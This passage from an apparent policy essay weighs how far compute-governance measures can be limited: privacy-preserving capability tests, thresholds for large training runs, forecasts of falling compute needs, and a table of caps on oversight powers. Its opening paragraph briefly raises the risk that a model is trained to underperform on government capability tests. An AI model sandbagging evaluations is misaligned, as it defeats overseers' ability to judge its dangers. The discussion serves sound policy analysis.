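The ban on content reduces the insurance value less than one might expect. Petrie and colleagues describe tests in which the examiner never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions, and they note that others have built a prototype with existing security features. With such tests, officials could learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon, without taking a copy of the model. However, a developer might train the model to perform badly on them, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule that out. Inspectors also need effective access to the building. Rehman complains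 that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" inspections, which give a cheat time to move equipment before they arrive.

Defining a large user is harder. The limit should apply to each customer's total use of compute rather than to the data centre, because thousands of small customers rent chips in the largest data centres. An official with the right to examine everything at a large site could examine a newspaper or a charity that rents eight chips there. Cloud companies' billing records make a per-customer limit possible, although a customer could split its work among several accounts or providers.

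*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests another dividing line, between chips for developing models and chips for running them. A veto over new rules could stop development while the chips that serve the public continued under a permanent baseline. The paper also suggests that governments could exempt consumer chips altogether, because intelligence agencies would probably notice a company or state stockpiling them, and restrictions on new ones would not affect the many already in use.

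But the same study recommends a low size threshold for registering older data-centre chips, partly because a register would make it easier to extend oversight to them later. An engineer would call this sensible preparation, but a critic would see it as the first half of the expansion that the compromise is supposed to prevent. A government that wanted the critic's support would have to give up that part of the register, and would then know less about small clusters if they became dangerous.

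### Why the compromise wears out

The compromise works only while dangerous models need a lot of compute. Buterin forecasts in *d/acc* that laptops will probably match today's supercomputers in five years, and a rough calculation makes this look plausible. If a laptop has a tenth of the training speed of an H100, then in three months it can do one 400,000th of the work of 40,000 H100s. Closing that gap in five years takes a thirteenfold gain every year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, so better algorithms and data would have to supply a nearly ninefold gain each year.

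Researchers disagree about how fast progress is. An often-cited paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third every year, the rate assumed so far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a factor of three, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. *From AGI to ASI* cites a newer estimate of six. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Ho guesses ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

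The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. Its analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the method. Its guess for the following year is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

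The table shows what some of these rates would mean for a model that today takes 10^26 operations and costs $520 million to train. In the last column, computing also gets 1.5 times cheaper every year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Years until training costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho's older paper | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 2.6 | 3.9 |
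| 10-fold | Ho's guess in 2026 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's guess for one year | 1.5 | 2.5 |

There are reasons to think small users will gain more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it traces, and both help large training runs more than small ones. In one of its comparisons, reported by Ho, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs 100,000 times larger, so its percentages are uncertain. Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, some of it produced by larger models. Small developers who use such data to catch up depend on somebody else having trained a frontier model first.

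Many people will not need to train a model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also finds that in August 2025 a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models often do better on benchmarks than in real use. A limit on large training runs can delay the first dangerous model, but it does not restrict who uses that model once its developer has published the weights. Even on MIRI's estimate, people get access this way sooner than training needs fall a hundredfold.

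Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. If they lower it from 10^26 to match a tenfold yearly fall, they will be monitoring $5 million runs after two years and $50,000 runs after four, which is the expansion to small users that the compromise forbids. If they leave the threshold alone, *m* shrinks. With the figures above, the compromise is worth less than the original uncapped system once *m* falls below 72 per cent. However, a system that kept up with the danger by covering small users would have higher costs and risks.

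Growth in the largest runs, however, is a reason to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and to review it regularly.

Some supporters would let the threshold rise with the frontier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that better algorithms also help the largest developers, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. On this view, regulators need to govern only the runs near the frontier. Suppose they monitor every run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, and the largest run's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An unmonitored run could then match a new frontier ability 11 months after it first appears if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or 7 months after if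 it falls tenfold.

Those months could be enough to repair software before many people have a model that can attack it, but would probably not be enough to protect a population against a new pathogen. How useful the compromise remains therefore depends on the kind of danger and on whether defenders use the time. Buterin likewise sees his own pause button as a way to gain time for better defences against cyberattacks and disease.

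### The main caps compared

The entries below are rough judgements, and they assume that each cap works as its designers intend.

| Cap | Emergencies still within reach | Expansion it prevents | How officials could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers instead of data | Most that depend on the size or place of a computation; fewer that depend on what a model can do | Searching old records for new purposes | Firmware update, unless the chip has no way to send more |
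| Proof without enforcement | Those in which the owner obeys or police can enter the site | Remote shut-off | Firmware update if the device can block work; otherwise new chips |
| Permanent floor for small clusters | Nearly all frontier emergencies today, but fewer every year | Cutting off small users | Replacing the chips, over several years |
| Approval by several independent parties | All, if enough of them sign in time | Most unjustified requests, unless the parties follow the same lead | Agreement among the parties, or a law that replaces them |
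| One signature for all devices | Only those serious enough to justify stopping everyone | Singling out a company | Making new chips that accept other keys |
| Constitutional protection of content | Most, because judges can still issue warrants | Blanket inspection of customers' data | A new court interpretation or an amendment |
| Statutory limit on purposes | All that fit the stated purpose | Open reuse, and secret reuse if someone discovers it | An ordinary vote, or a secret reinterpretation |
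| Emergency powers that need growing majorities | Short ones; long pauses need very broad support | Permanent emergencies | An ordinary vote to repeal the rule, or use of another power |
| Deep scrutiny of large users only | Most today, but a shrinking share as compute needs fall | Spread to start-ups, universities and the public | Lowering a number, unless a permanent floor in the chips protects small users |
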